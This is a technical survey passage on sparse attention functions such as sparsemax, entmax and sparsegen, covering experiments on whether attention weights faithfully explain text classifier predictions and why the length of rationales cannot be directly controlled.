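Both designs have a single list of weights for each text. A transformer has one for every position in every attention head, and there are usually several heads in each of many layers. For a single head, Vasylenko and colleagues write the computation in one layer as:

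u_i = v_i + p_i1·norm(v_1) + … + p_in·norm(v_n)

new v_i = u_i + FFN(norm(u_i))

Here v_i is the vector at position i, p_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, norm rescales a vector, and FFN is a small network that processes each position separately. If the sum stops at position i, the formula describes models that read from left to right. The first term, v_i, is the residual connection, which carries the vector forward to the next layer regardless of the attention weights. If p_ij is zero, one term drops out of one sum, in one head of one layer.

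A word can get zero weight in one layer and still affect the prediction. Suppose a two-layer transformer reads "The food was not good" and predicts the label from a special position at the start of the text. In the first layer, "good" attends to "not", so the vector at "good" includes the negation. In the second layer, the special position attends only to "good". A rationale taken from the second layer would leave out "not", although the prediction depends on it. The recurrent encoder has the same problem, except that here attention mixes information between words. With several heads, the special position could also give "not" zero weight in one head and a large weight in another.

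Vasylenko and colleagues showed that if every list of weights has at most s nonzero entries, the number of paths through L layers grows as s^L, compared with n^L for softmax on a text of n words. They count this as an advantage in training, because the gradient spreads over fewer paths. The number of remaining paths is still large for an explanation. With three nonzero weights per position, six layers allow 3^6 = 729 paths to a single output position, more than the 280 words of an average IMDB review, so every word could still be connected to the prediction.

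Exact zeros make it possible to check whether a word can influence the output. Starting from the output position, a program can follow every nonzero weight and every residual connection back through all heads and layers. With sparsemax or entmax, if no path reaches a word, small changes to its vector don't affect the output, because the weights have zero derivative with respect to scores below the threshold. A large change could still raise the word's score above a threshold and open a path. Softmax doesn't allow this check, because it gives every permitted position a positive weight.

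In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, Basu (2026) trained transformers with two layers and four heads to predict abnormal laboratory results from patients' records. Each input position stood for a medical encounter, such as a visit, and a record could fill up to 256 positions. When Basu replaced softmax with 1.5-entmax or sparsemax, between 98.3 and 99.5 percent of the last layer's attention weights were exactly zero across 32 records, leaving an average of about one to four nonzero weights out of 256. Padding in short records may account for some of the zeros.

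Predictive performance changed little. Basu compared the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the abnormality above one without it. The paper reports differences from softmax of at most 0.015, but its figures for high potassium differ by 0.023 (0.632 with softmax and 0.609 with sparsemax). The study did not test whether the weights explain the predictions. The zeros also come only from the last layer, after the first layer may have mixed information across encounters, so they do not show which encounters the model ignored.

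Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse in every layer of existing language models. Their method keeps softmax and adds a gate to each connection between two tokens, the words or word pieces that the model processes. The gate is either 0 or 1, and during training the model samples it with a probability that depends on the two tokens. The contribution of token j to position i becomes:

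gate_ij · softmax weight_ij · value_j

where value_j is a vector computed from token j. Training reduces the expected number of open gates as far as it can while keeping the model's loss close to a target. An adjustable multiplier relaxes the pressure for sparsity whenever the loss rises above the target.

The results were striking for models that had learned with dense attention.

| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Connections left |
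|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo kept most of its performance on a range of standard tests. In GPT-2, the average token has far less than one open connection per head. Sparsemax could not produce this pattern because its weights must sum to 1, so every position keeps at least one connection. With gates, a head can contribute nothing, and the residual connection carries the vector forward.

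Even 0.22 percent leaves many connections. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens. Each of the model's 144 heads allows 2,080 connections on such a sequence, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the percentage refers to these allowed connections, about 660 remain across all heads, or roughly ten per token.

A closed gate is also weaker than a sparsemax zero in one respect, because the softmax weights depend on the scores of all tokens, including those behind closed gates. Suppose two tokens have softmax weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second token's gate is closed. The first token keeps its weight of 0.6, but that weight would change if the second token's score changed. Under sparsemax, a small change in the score of a token below the threshold would not change the other weights.

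The main benefit Draye and colleagues report is that the sparse models are easier to analyse. They looked for the smallest set of heads that accounts for 90 percent of a model's preference for a correct answer over an incorrect one. When the task was to copy a letter from an earlier string, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across all their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

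In a separate analysis, they traced how "large" led GPT-2 to complete the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five heads accounted for 80 percent of the influence in the sparse version, compared with more than forty in the original. Skipping connections with closed gates cut the time for such analyses from hours to minutes.

These gains are useful to researchers who study a model's mechanisms, but Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits (the small sets of components found this way) as complete explanations. Their search stops at 90 percent of the preference, and their method leaves the feed-forward networks between the attention layers dense. More generally, Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour, partly because models often have several redundant pathways for the same task. Components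 outside the circuit may also handle unusual inputs, so a word that seems irrelevant on the tested prompts may still matter on others.

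## Testing whether sparse attention is easier to interpret than softmax attention

Experiments on text classifiers have tested whether exact zeros make attention a better explanation. They take most of their methods from a 2019 dispute about softmax attention.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, researchers often displayed attention weights as heatmaps, shading the words with large weights as if those words had caused the prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this reading by checking whether words with large weights also matter by other measures, and whether moving the weights to other words changes the prediction.

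To test the first, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if both rankings put every pair of words in the same order, and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance. On IMDB film reviews, tau averaged 0.37 for a BiLSTM, a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions, and about 0.65 for an encoder that processes each word separately. When they ranked words by the effect of deleting each one, instead of by gradient, tau was about 0.30 for the BiLSTM. They suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the low agreement, because its hidden states mix information from many words.

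For the second test, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". A different set highlighted "was" but produced practically the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. When the model had found evidence of diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

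Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker requirement, that attention correctly rank the hidden states rather than the words. They erased a hidden state by setting its weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. In 84 to 90 percent of test texts, neither erasing the state with the largest weight nor erasing a random state changed the decision of recurrent models with a final attention layer over sentences.

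They then erased states in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In models that attended over hundreds of words, the decision often didn't change until most of the states were erased, so the evidence lay partly in the many small weights that a heatmap hardly shows. In models without an encoder, decisions changed after far fewer erasures, and the attention ranking worked about as well as the gradient ranking. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated the erasure test and reported a similar problem in a standard recurrent model, except on question answering, where erasing by attention changed the decision quickly.

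Neither of the 2019 studies tested sparse attention, although Jain and Wallace named hard, sparse attention as a promising remedy. Exact zeros solve part of the problem that Serrano and Smith found. Under sparsemax, erasing every hidden state with zero weight leaves the prediction unchanged, so the prediction cannot depend on a long tail of small weights. However, exact zeros do not fix the mismatch between a hidden state and the word at its position.

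Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had found their alternative weights. The search treated each text separately and disconnected the weights from the part of the model that computes them, so it did not show that any trained model would produce such weights. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. They were able to train whole models that copied the original predictions while making attention as different as possible, but the differences were smaller than in the text-by-text search.

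Their most useful test put fixed attention weights into a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. On IMDB, this network had an F1 score of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, and only 0.700 with weights from the adversarial model. The BiLSTM's attention therefore gave more weight to words that were informative even in isolation.

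Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the learned weights with equal ones in the original models. On AG News, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Learned attention weights barely improve the model on a dataset like this, so it is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. Overall, they concluded that attention can supply plausible explanations, but that the adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

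### Guessing the decision from the selected words

Treviso and Martins compared sparse attention with other explainers in the same guessing test that they used for their jointly trained explainer. In this test, an explainer passes on some words of a text without their order, and a person or a simple linear model guesses the classifier's decision from them. They chose a simple model because a powerful one might guess well even from bad explanations.

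The communication success rate is the share of texts for which the guess is right:

success rate = (number of texts where reader's guess = classifier's decision) / (number of texts)

The true label plays no part. If the classifier mistakes a favourable review for a negative one, the reader succeeds by guessing "negative".

The table shows the machine reader's results on film reviews and SNLI. For SNLI, the explainer chose words from the premise, and the reader also received the whole hypothesis.

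| Words passed to the reader | Classifier's attention | Words, IMDB | Success, IMDB (%) | Words, SNLI | Success, SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Softmax | 10 | 67.30 | 4 | 75.83 |
| Top by gradient | Softmax | 10 | 86.30 | 4 | 76.74 |
| Top by erasure | Softmax | 10 | 92.17 | 4 | 77.88 |
| Top by weight | Softmax | 10 | 93.06 | 4 | 78.66 |
| Top by weight | Sparsemax | 10 | 93.34 | 4 | 82.89 |
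| All with nonzero weight | Sparsemax | 12.94 | 93.24 | 8.27 | 82.04 |
| All with nonzero weight | 1.5-entmax | 28.23 | 92.55 | 12.96 | 77.25 |
| HardKuma's selection | HardKuma model | 24.18 | 94.72 | 6.40 | 74.98 |

HardKuma, a rationalizer that samples its selection at random during training, has the highest success rate in the IMDB column, 94.72. This does not show that it chose better words than sparsemax, because, as Treviso and Martins point out, success rates are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier. Two classifiers make different decisions, and one's may be easier to guess. If a classifier did little more than count positive and negative words, a linear reader could guess its decisions easily even if its explanations were poor.

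Four of the rows do explain the same softmax classifier. Among these, attention did slightly better than erasure and much better than gradients on the film reviews. The erasure method also relied on attention, though. It blanked out the word with the largest attention weight, ran the classifier again, and repeated this until it had enough words, so it needed one run of the classifier for each word it selected.

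The success rates of sparsemax and softmax are not directly comparable, because changing the attention function means training a different classifier. Whether the zeros themselves help can be tested within a single sparsemax classifier, by comparing explanations made of the k words with the largest weights against explanations made of the full support, which is every word with nonzero weight. The two conveyed the classifier's decision about equally well. On IMDB, the success rate was 93.34 percent with the top ten words and 93.24 percent with the full support of about 13 words. The full support did 0.85 points worse than the top four words on SNLI and 1.05 points better than the top ten on Yelp business reviews. On the other two datasets the rates were identical, probably because the support there usually had fewer than k words.

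The machine reader's accuracy on the true labels gives a fairer comparison of the two functions, because those labels are the same for every classifier. With the same number of top-weighted words, the reader scored 89.46 percent on IMDB for softmax and 89.57 for sparsemax. Softmax was ahead by 1.13 points on AgNews and by half a point on SST, and sparsemax was ahead by 0.81 on Yelp. Sparsemax was clearly better only on SNLI, where the selected words help the reader least, with 74.76 percent compared to 71.00 for softmax.

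Treviso and Martins also varied the number of words in the message. Success first rose as messages got longer, then fell as they approached the whole text, and a message containing the whole text explains nothing.

In the human version of the test, two annotators guessed the decision for each of the 200 film reviews and 200 SNLI pairs.

| Words shown | Classifier's attention | Words, IMDB | Decisions recovered by people, IMDB (%) | Words, SNLI | Decisions recovered by people, SNLI (%) |
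|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top by gradient | Softmax | 5 | 73.50 | 4 | 65.75 |
| Top by erasure | Softmax | 5 | 89.25 | 4 | 72.50 |
| Top by weight | Softmax | 5 | 89.25 | 4 | 72.00 |
| Top by weight | Sparsemax | 5 | 89.00 | 4 | 68.25 |
| All with nonzero weight | Sparsemax | 12.8 | 87.75 | 8.0 | 72.25 |
| HardKuma's selection | HardKuma model | 24.3 | 83.75 | 6.4 | 79.25 |

On film reviews, people did no better with the full sparsemax support than with its five top words, although they saw more than twice as many words. The difference was 1.25 points, or five guesses out of 400. On SNLI, they did four points better with the full support, a difference of 16 guesses. With both functions, people recovered most decisions on film reviews but far fewer on sentence pairs, where word order often matters and the display did not preserve it.

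These results are good evidence that sparse attention selects words from which a reader can tell the model's decision, but weak evidence that it does so better than choosing the words with the highest softmax weights. They do not measure faithfulness, and Treviso and Martins treat communication success as a criterion of plausibility.

### Measuring which words influenced the decision

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) reused Jain and Wallace's methods to test how sparsity affects their results. They trained a BiLSTM and a small two-layer transformer on each of three datasets, IMDB, SST and 20News (newsgroup posts about either hockey or baseball). Both models used attention over the encoder's hidden states.

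They first measured how far each hidden state depends on different words. For a given hidden state, they computed how strongly a small change to each word's vector would change the state's magnitude, and divided by the total so that the shares p_i sum to 1. They then took the normalised entropy of the shares for a text of n words:

entropy = −(p_1·log p_1 + … + p_n·log p_n) / log n

The result is 0 if a single word determines the hidden state and 1 if all words influence it equally.

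| Encoder and attention | IMDB | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The IMDB texts in this collection average 179 words. At that length, an entropy of 0.71 corresponds to about 40 equally influential words. A single selected position may therefore stand for a large part of the review, with sparsemax as much as with softmax. Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparse attention may encourage the encoder to mix words more. Their own figures do not support this, since the entropy is lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons.

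In another experiment, they pushed the BiLSTM's attention on IMDB almost as far as possible from its original distribution. Accuracy fell to 0.76 when they kept all the other parameters fixed, but stayed at 0.90 when they trained a new model under the same pressure. The new model's encoder had apparently learned to move the evidence to the positions the attention now had to use.

They then compared attention with importance, using Kendall's tau once for the hidden states and once for the input words. They measured importance by gradients and by leave-one-out deletion. These are the averages for the gradient measure:

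| Encoder and attention | Hidden states: IMDB | 20News | SST | Input words: IMDB | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

For the BiLSTM, sparsemax weights showed almost perfectly which hidden states mattered, but they brought no such improvement over softmax for the input words. On IMDB, the correlation between attention weights and the importance of input words dropped from 0.36 with softmax to 0.31 with sparsemax for the BiLSTM, and from 0.67 to 0.44 for the transformer. On the same reviews, the correlation also tended to fall as attention became sparser. Meister and colleagues concluded that sparsity may make attention less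 suitable as an explanation.

The full results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Sparsemax lowered the correlation between attention and word importance in four of the six gradient comparisons, but on SST it raised the BiLSTM's correlation from 0.25 to 0.45. With leave-one-out deletion, sparsemax lowered the correlation in three comparisons and raised it in three. For example, the BiLSTM's correlation on 20News rose from 0.17 to 0.23. The results support the claim that sparsity does not reliably help interpretability, but give much less support to the claim that it harms it.

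#### How ties affect the correlations

Part of the pattern also comes from the statistic. Meister and colleagues used a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties:

tau-b = (C − D) / √(U_a · U_b)

C is the number of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that are in opposite orders. U_a is the number of pairs whose attention weights differ, and U_b is the number whose importance differs. Softmax weights are hardly ever tied, but all the words that sparsemax gives zero weight are tied with each other.

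Suppose a review has 179 words and the support contains 13 of them, close to the average that Treviso and Martins found on IMDB. There are 15,931 pairs of words, but only 2,236 have different weights, because in all the others both weights are zero. If the importance of the words has no ties, even perfect agreement on those 2,236 pairs gives a tau-b of:

2,236 / √(2,236 · 15,931) = 0.37

Softmax weights could reach 1 on the same review. The BiLSTM's 0.31 could therefore reflect quite close agreement, and values should trend downward as the support shrinks, because the maximum possible value falls. The maximum in the experiment depends on support sizes that the paper does not give. The transformer's 0.44 on IMDB, for instance, is possible only if its support was usually larger than 13 words.

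Among the hidden states, ties have the opposite effect. A hidden state with zero weight also has zero importance, because neither deleting it nor changing it slightly affects the weighted sum. The two lists therefore have the same ties, so U_a and U_b are both 2,236. In 2,158 of these pairs, one state is in the support and the other is not, so the rankings must agree. Even if attention ordered the 13 selected states at random, tau-b would average about 0.97. The 0.98 in the table confirms that the zeros work as designed, but it gives little evidence about whether larger weights within the support mean more influence.

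The transformer results only partly fit this account. The transformer's attention correlated weakly with the importance of the hidden states as measured by leave-one-out deletion, at 0.05 to 0.16 for softmax and 0.15 to 0.25 for sparsemax. The paper does not explain why these correlations are so low.

#### A contradiction over entropy

Besides measuring correlation, Meister and colleagues asked whether sparse attention makes a decision depend on fewer words. They computed the normalised entropy again, this time for the influence of each word on the prediction. The entropy would be low if a few words decided the prediction, but it was quite high in all their models, so a short selection could not contain all the influential words. Ties in the attention weights do not affect this result.

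They then varied the sparsity with sparsegen, a generalisation of sparsemax with a parameter λ below 1. In its simplest form it minimises:

(a_1 − s_1)² + … + (a_n − s_n)² − λ·(a_1² + … + a_n²)

This is the same as dividing all scores by 1 − λ and then applying sparsemax, so a larger λ gives sparser weights. For the four scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, λ = −1 gives (0.53, 0.38, 0.08, 0), λ = 0 gives the sparsemax weights (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0), and λ = 0.75 puts all the weight on the first word.

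In the results table, all six correlations between λ and the entropy of word importance are negative, from −0.409 for the transformer on 20News to −0.935 for the BiLSTM on IMDB. Since a larger λ means sparser attention, entropy falls as attention becomes sparser, and influence is concentrated on fewer words. This contradicts the paper's text, which states that entropy rises with sparsity.

The two statements cannot both be right under the paper's definitions. The version that Meister and colleagues published at ACL has the same six numbers and the same sentence. Perhaps the signs in the table are reversed, or the sentence misreads them. If the table is correct, this part of the evidence favours sparse attention, but by an unknown amount, because a correlation of −0.935 shows that entropy changes steadily with λ but does not show how much it changes.

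Later accounts have overstated the negative result. The 2022 survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* reports that sparsity decreased plausibility in these experiments, but they did not measure plausibility in the sense of how convincing people find an explanation. Meister and colleagues had used the word differently, writing that sparsity may make it "less plausible" that attention can serve as a tool for understanding models.

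### Tests in which the right answer is known

Gradients and deletion are imperfect measures of influence, so when they disagree with attention, either could be wrong. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) avoided this problem by building a task in which only one part of the input determines the label. Each input was a mosaic of nine small pictures, of which one showed a car, a plane or a bird and the other eight came from seven unrelated classes. The model had to say whether the mosaic contained a car, a plane or a bird, and training never revealed which of the nine pictures showed it.

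The model scores each picture separately, turns the scores into attention weights, and classifies the weighted average. One design averages the raw pictures, and the other averages features from the sixth layer of the network that computes the scores. Pandey and colleagues counted how often the relevant picture got the highest score.

| Averaged input | Attention | Label accuracy (%) | Relevant picture ranked first (%) | Weights above 0.01 |
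|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pictures | Softmax | 95.04 | 79.77 | 4.23 |
| Raw pictures | Softmax with sparsity penalty | 94.76 | 79.97 | 3.49 |
| Raw pictures | Sparsemax | 95.80 | 91.43 | 1.91 |
| Raw pictures | Spherical softmax | 95.17 | 91.07 | 2.61 |
| Sixth-layer features | Softmax | 95.12 | 86.21 | 4.74 |
| Sixth-layer features | Softmax with sparsity penalty | 95.39 | 83.64 | 3.61 |
| Sixth-layer features | Sparsemax | 94.23 | 85.54 | 2.46 |
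| Sixth-layer features | Spherical softmax | 95.07 | 91.34 | 4.75 |

Sparsemax found the relevant picture almost 12 percentage points more often than softmax when attention used the raw pictures, with about the same accuracy. This advantage disappeared with sixth-layer features. Mixing between positions cannot be the reason, because the network processes each picture separately at every layer. Sparsemax also did not help on a simpler dataset of points in a plane. It scored 77.08 percent against 77.80 for softmax when the model averaged the raw points, and 87.17 against 86.95 when it averaged features from a hidden layer.

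Sparsity alone does not seem to explain the gain either. The penalty made softmax attention sparser but hardly changed how often it found the relevant picture, and with sixth-layer features it found the picture less often. Spherical softmax squares the scores and divides each square by the sum of the squares. With sixth-layer features, it spread its weight as widely as softmax but found the relevant picture five points more often. The attention function affects which scores the model learns, and this may matter more than how many attention weights are zero.

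The study also shows how an accurate model can attend to the wrong thing. Suppose cars and birds score higher than the background pictures, but planes score lower. In a mosaic with a plane, the weight then falls on background pictures, and the classifier can learn to answer "plane" whenever it receives background. Its answers are always right, but its attention falls on the relevant picture in only two thirds of cases. Simple models that Pandey and colleagues trained on two-dimensional points behaved this way, with 100 percent accuracy and about 67 percent correct focus. Those models used softmax, but nothing in sparsemax prevents the same outcome, and its exact zeros could make the wrong selection look more definite.

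*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) compares entmax with a random mask that removes the same number of connections, a control that the text experiments lack. The task was to label the individual regions of an image using CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Entmax in the last layer improved the labels and the random mask did not, so the benefit came from which connections entmax removed. Sharpening the softmax weights without creating zeros also helped, but less. This is good evidence that a threshold on the scores removes the less useful connections, at least in this model. However, the experiment measured the quality of the labels and did not test whether the remaining connections explain them.

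### Words that convey a decision and words that influence it

The communication and correlation experiments used similar models, including recurrent classifiers with attention over hidden states, and both included the IMDB and SST datasets. Their conclusions differ mainly because they measured different things. Treviso and Martins tested whether a reader can infer the model's decision from the selected words, while Meister and colleagues tested whether the selected words are the ones that influenced that decision.

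Both results can hold for a single review. Suppose that for "A dull story with awful acting", sparsemax puts all the weight on the hidden state at "awful", so the rationale is that single word. Any reader who sees it will guess that the classifier chose "negative", so communication succeeds. But the encoder also mixes information from "dull" into that hidden state. If a small change to the vector for "dull" affects the prediction twice as much as the same change to the vector for "awful", the gradient measure ranks "dull" first, even though the rationale omits it.

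The results of Treviso and Martins are direct evidence, as they also concluded, that the words which cause the largest local changes in the output need not be the most informative. Words with the largest gradients, which are the most influential by one of the measures Meister and colleagues used, were the worst at conveying the decision, apart from random words. On film reviews, people recovered 73.50 percent of decisions from them, compared with 89.25 percent from the words with the top softmax weights.

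A high success rate therefore cannot answer the objection based on the correlation tests, though a rationale that correlates poorly with gradients can still be useful to someone who only wants a hint of what the text contains. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on a forbidden word needs the influence test, and on that test sparsemax has shown no dependable advantage over softmax when the encoder mixes words.

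A more recent experiment shows the same separation in a transformer, though it did not compare sparsemax with softmax. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one attention head of the language model BERT to put its weight on the words that people had marked as evidence of hate speech. Agreement with the human marks, measured by an F1 score for overlapping spans, was 0.539, about four times the 0.130 for ordinary BERT attention. Sufficiency was also better, at −0.013 against 0.057, where lower is better. But deleting the words that the trained attention highlighted affected the prediction slightly less than with ordinary attention, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.417 against 0.447.

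## Why the number of selected words cannot be set

A user cannot set a plain sparsemax classifier to select at most 20 words, or at most 15 percent of the text, as a rationale. The length of each rationale is known only after the model has computed the weights. Guerreiro and Martins describe this as the lack of "a direct handle" on sparsity.

In the plain pipeline, a network computes scores, sparsemax or entmax turns them into weights, and training reduces the prediction error. The user cannot specify a number of words to select or an upper limit that holds during training. At least one other attention function that produces exact zeros does let the user fix the length.

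### How gaps between scores determine the length

Step 2 of the sparsemax algorithm decides how many words are in the support. Its condition is easier to interpret after subtracting k·s_(k) from both sides. Sparsemax selects the word with the k-th highest score if:

d_k = (s_(1) − s_(k)) + … + (s_(k−1) − s_(k)) < 1

The quantity d_k is the sum of the differences between the kth-highest score and each score above it. For the earlier scores z = (1.2, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5), d_2 is 0.3, d_3 is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, and d_4 is 1.7 + 1.4 + 0.8 = 3.9. Of these, only d_2 is below 1, so the support has two words.

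The condition includes neither the length of the text nor the overall level of the scores. If the highest score exceeds the next highest by 1 or more, sparsemax selects a single word, however long the text is. If all the scores are equal, every d_k is zero and the rationale is the whole text.

Words tied for the highest score set a minimum length for the rationale. Vasylenko and colleagues proved that if k words share the highest score and all others score lower, entmax selects exactly the k tied words once the gap is large enough. For sparsemax, the gap must be at least 1/k. With twenty tied words, a gap of 0.05 is enough to exclude the others, but all twenty remain selected however large the gap becomes.

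The gaps between the scores come from the scorer, the part of the network that computes them. Training adjusts the scorer to reduce prediction error, and the length of the rationale is a side effect. Even when two scorers rank the words of a text identically, one can lead to a single selected word and the other to the whole text.

### Why the usual length penalty has no effect

Many rationalizers control length with a penalty. If the model gives each word a mask value of 0 or 1, the sum of these values is the number of selected words. Adding a multiple of this sum to the loss penalizes long rationales.

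The same penalty has no effect on attention weights, because they sum to 1 whether the support has one word or three hundred, so the penalty only adds a constant to the loss. The penalty has the same derivative with respect to every weight, and backpropagation through sparsemax subtracts the average derivative over the support, so the penalty's gradient with respect to every score is zero.

Counting the nonzero weights would measure the length correctly, but the count's gradient cannot guide training. In the four-word example, the count stays at 2 as the third score rises from 0.3 to 0.55, then jumps to 3 just above 0.55. The gradient is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump. Martins and Astudillo also note that the size of the support is not a continuous function of the scores. Random sampling could estimate how the count responds to the scores, but it would bring back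 the noise that sparse attention avoids.

A smooth substitute is the sum of squared weights. It equals 1 when one word has all the weight and 1/k when k words share the weight equally, so rewarding a large sum should shorten the rationale. If the reward has strength μ, each score in a support of k words receives the gradient:

−2μ·(a_i − 1/k)

Training then raises the scores of words with above-average weight and lowers the others, some of which eventually drop out. For the weights (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0), the gradients are −0.3μ for the first word and 0.3μ for the second, so weight shifts from the second to the first.

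This changes the length but does not cap it. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.9 and a hundred others have 0.001 each. The sum of squares is 0.8101, compared with 0.5 for two words that share the weight equally, so the reward is higher for the rationale of 101 words than for the rationale of two. In general, a sum of squares equal to q implies only that at least 1/q words are selected, whereas the user wants an upper limit. And if all the selected words have equal weights, the gradient is zero, even when the selection is the whole text.

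A larger μ usually shortens the average rationale, but the user has to train several models to find out which μ gives which average length. The rationale for an individual text can exceed that average by any amount.

### Temperature and sparsegen

Another option is to rescale the scores before applying sparsemax, usually by dividing them by a fixed number called the temperature. The table shows the effect on the four scores, together with the equivalent value of λ in sparsegen, the generalisation of sparsemax that Meister and colleagues used to vary sparsity.

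| Scores multiplied by | Temperature | λ in sparsegen | Weights | Words selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.65, 0.35, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | −1 | 0.533, 0.383, 0.083, 0 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 4 | −3 | 0.431, 0.356, 0.206, 0.006 | 4 |

When the scores are fixed, multiplying them by c controls the number of selected words. This multiplies every d_k by c, so a larger c can remove words but never add any.

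During training, however, the scores change. Suppose the user sets the temperature to 0.25 to get one-word rationales. A scorer whose outputs are four times smaller then produces exactly the weights that the original scorer produced at temperature 1. In the additive attention that Treviso and Martins use, the last step multiplies a vector by learned parameters, so dividing those parameters by four gives such a scorer. The model can therefore produce the same weights at any temperature, so fixing the temperature doesn't rule out any rationale length or change the lowest prediction error the model can reach.

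The temperature can still influence rationale length in practice. Training starts from random parameters, stops after a limited number of steps, and often includes a penalty on large parameters, so the scorer may only partly compensate for the temperature. But the user cannot predict the length from the temperature. Guerreiro and Martins trained their sparsemax models with temperatures of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, which multiply the scores by 20, 10 or 5, and rationale length still varied between runs.

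Even if the scorer did not compensate, a single temperature would not suit every text. For a second text with the scores (2.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0), sparsemax selects exactly two words if the multiplier is between 0.40 and 0.48. For the first text, the multiplier must be between 0.67 and 3.33, so no single value selects two words in both. A user could adjust the temperature of a trained model until the average number of selected words over many texts was right, but the number would still vary from text to text.

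Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, introduced sparsegen to give users explicit control over sparsity. Its λ term is the same sum of squares as in the penalty above, now inside the attention function instead of the loss. Expanding the squares in the quantity that sparsegen minimises shows why changing λ amounts to rescaling the scores:

(1 − λ)·(a_1² + … + a_n²) − 2·(a_1·s_1 + … + a_n·s_n) + constant

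Since λ is below 1, dividing by 1 − λ does not change which weights are best. The result is, up to a constant, the squared distance between the weights and the rescaled scores s_i/(1 − λ). Sparsegen is thus sparsemax with a temperature of 1 − λ, and a scorer can undo it in the same way. (An early passage in the paper reverses the effect of λ, but its equations and later discussion agree that a larger λ gives fewer words.)

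Laha and colleagues are right that, for a given list of scores, changing λ can reach a sparser solution whenever one exists. They also trained separate translation and summarisation models with different values of λ, and a larger λ gave sparser attention on average over the test data, so the scorers evidently did not cancel its effect completely. However, they chose the final λ by validation accuracy, not by a target length, so the experiment shows that λ shifts the average sparsity but not that a user can set it. Sparsegen's translation accuracy was similar to or better than that of sparsemax and softmax. On French-to-English translation, it scored 37.27 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 36.73 for sparsemax and 36.38 for softmax. In the other direction, sparsegen and sparsemax tied at 35.78, just below softmax at 36.00.

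### Changing alpha

Meister and colleagues write that sparsemax has no explicit way to control the degree of sparsity, and that entmax and sparsegen provide one. Entmax and sparsegen do provide this control when the scores are fixed, but not while the model is still learning them.

With entmax, a word enters the support if the following sum over all higher-scoring words is below 1:

Σ [(α − 1)·(s_(j) − s_(k))]^(1/(α − 1))

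For α = 2, this sum is d_k again. For α = 1.5, each gap is halved and squared, so small gaps count for much less. In the four-word example, the sum is 0.29 for the third word and 1.37 for the fourth, so 1.5-entmax selects three words instead of two.

If the scorer doubles its outputs, the sums grow fourfold. The third word's sum becomes 1.17, and 1.5-entmax selects the same two words as sparsemax did on the original scores. The weights are then 0.71 and 0.29 instead of 0.65 and 0.35, so changing α is not the same as changing the temperature. But a scorer can also reproduce the exact sparsemax weights, because any list of weights a is the output of α-entmax for the scores a_i^(α−1)/(α − 1). With α = 1.5, the scores (1.61, 1.18, 0, 0) give the weights (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0).

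Rescaling the last layer is enough to compensate for a temperature but not for α, so the choice of α may have a more lasting effect on length. It still sets no limit, since for every α above 1 the model can select anything from one word to the whole text. Letting the model learn α gives the user even less control, because training then adjusts α to reduce the prediction error.

### Lengths measured in trained models

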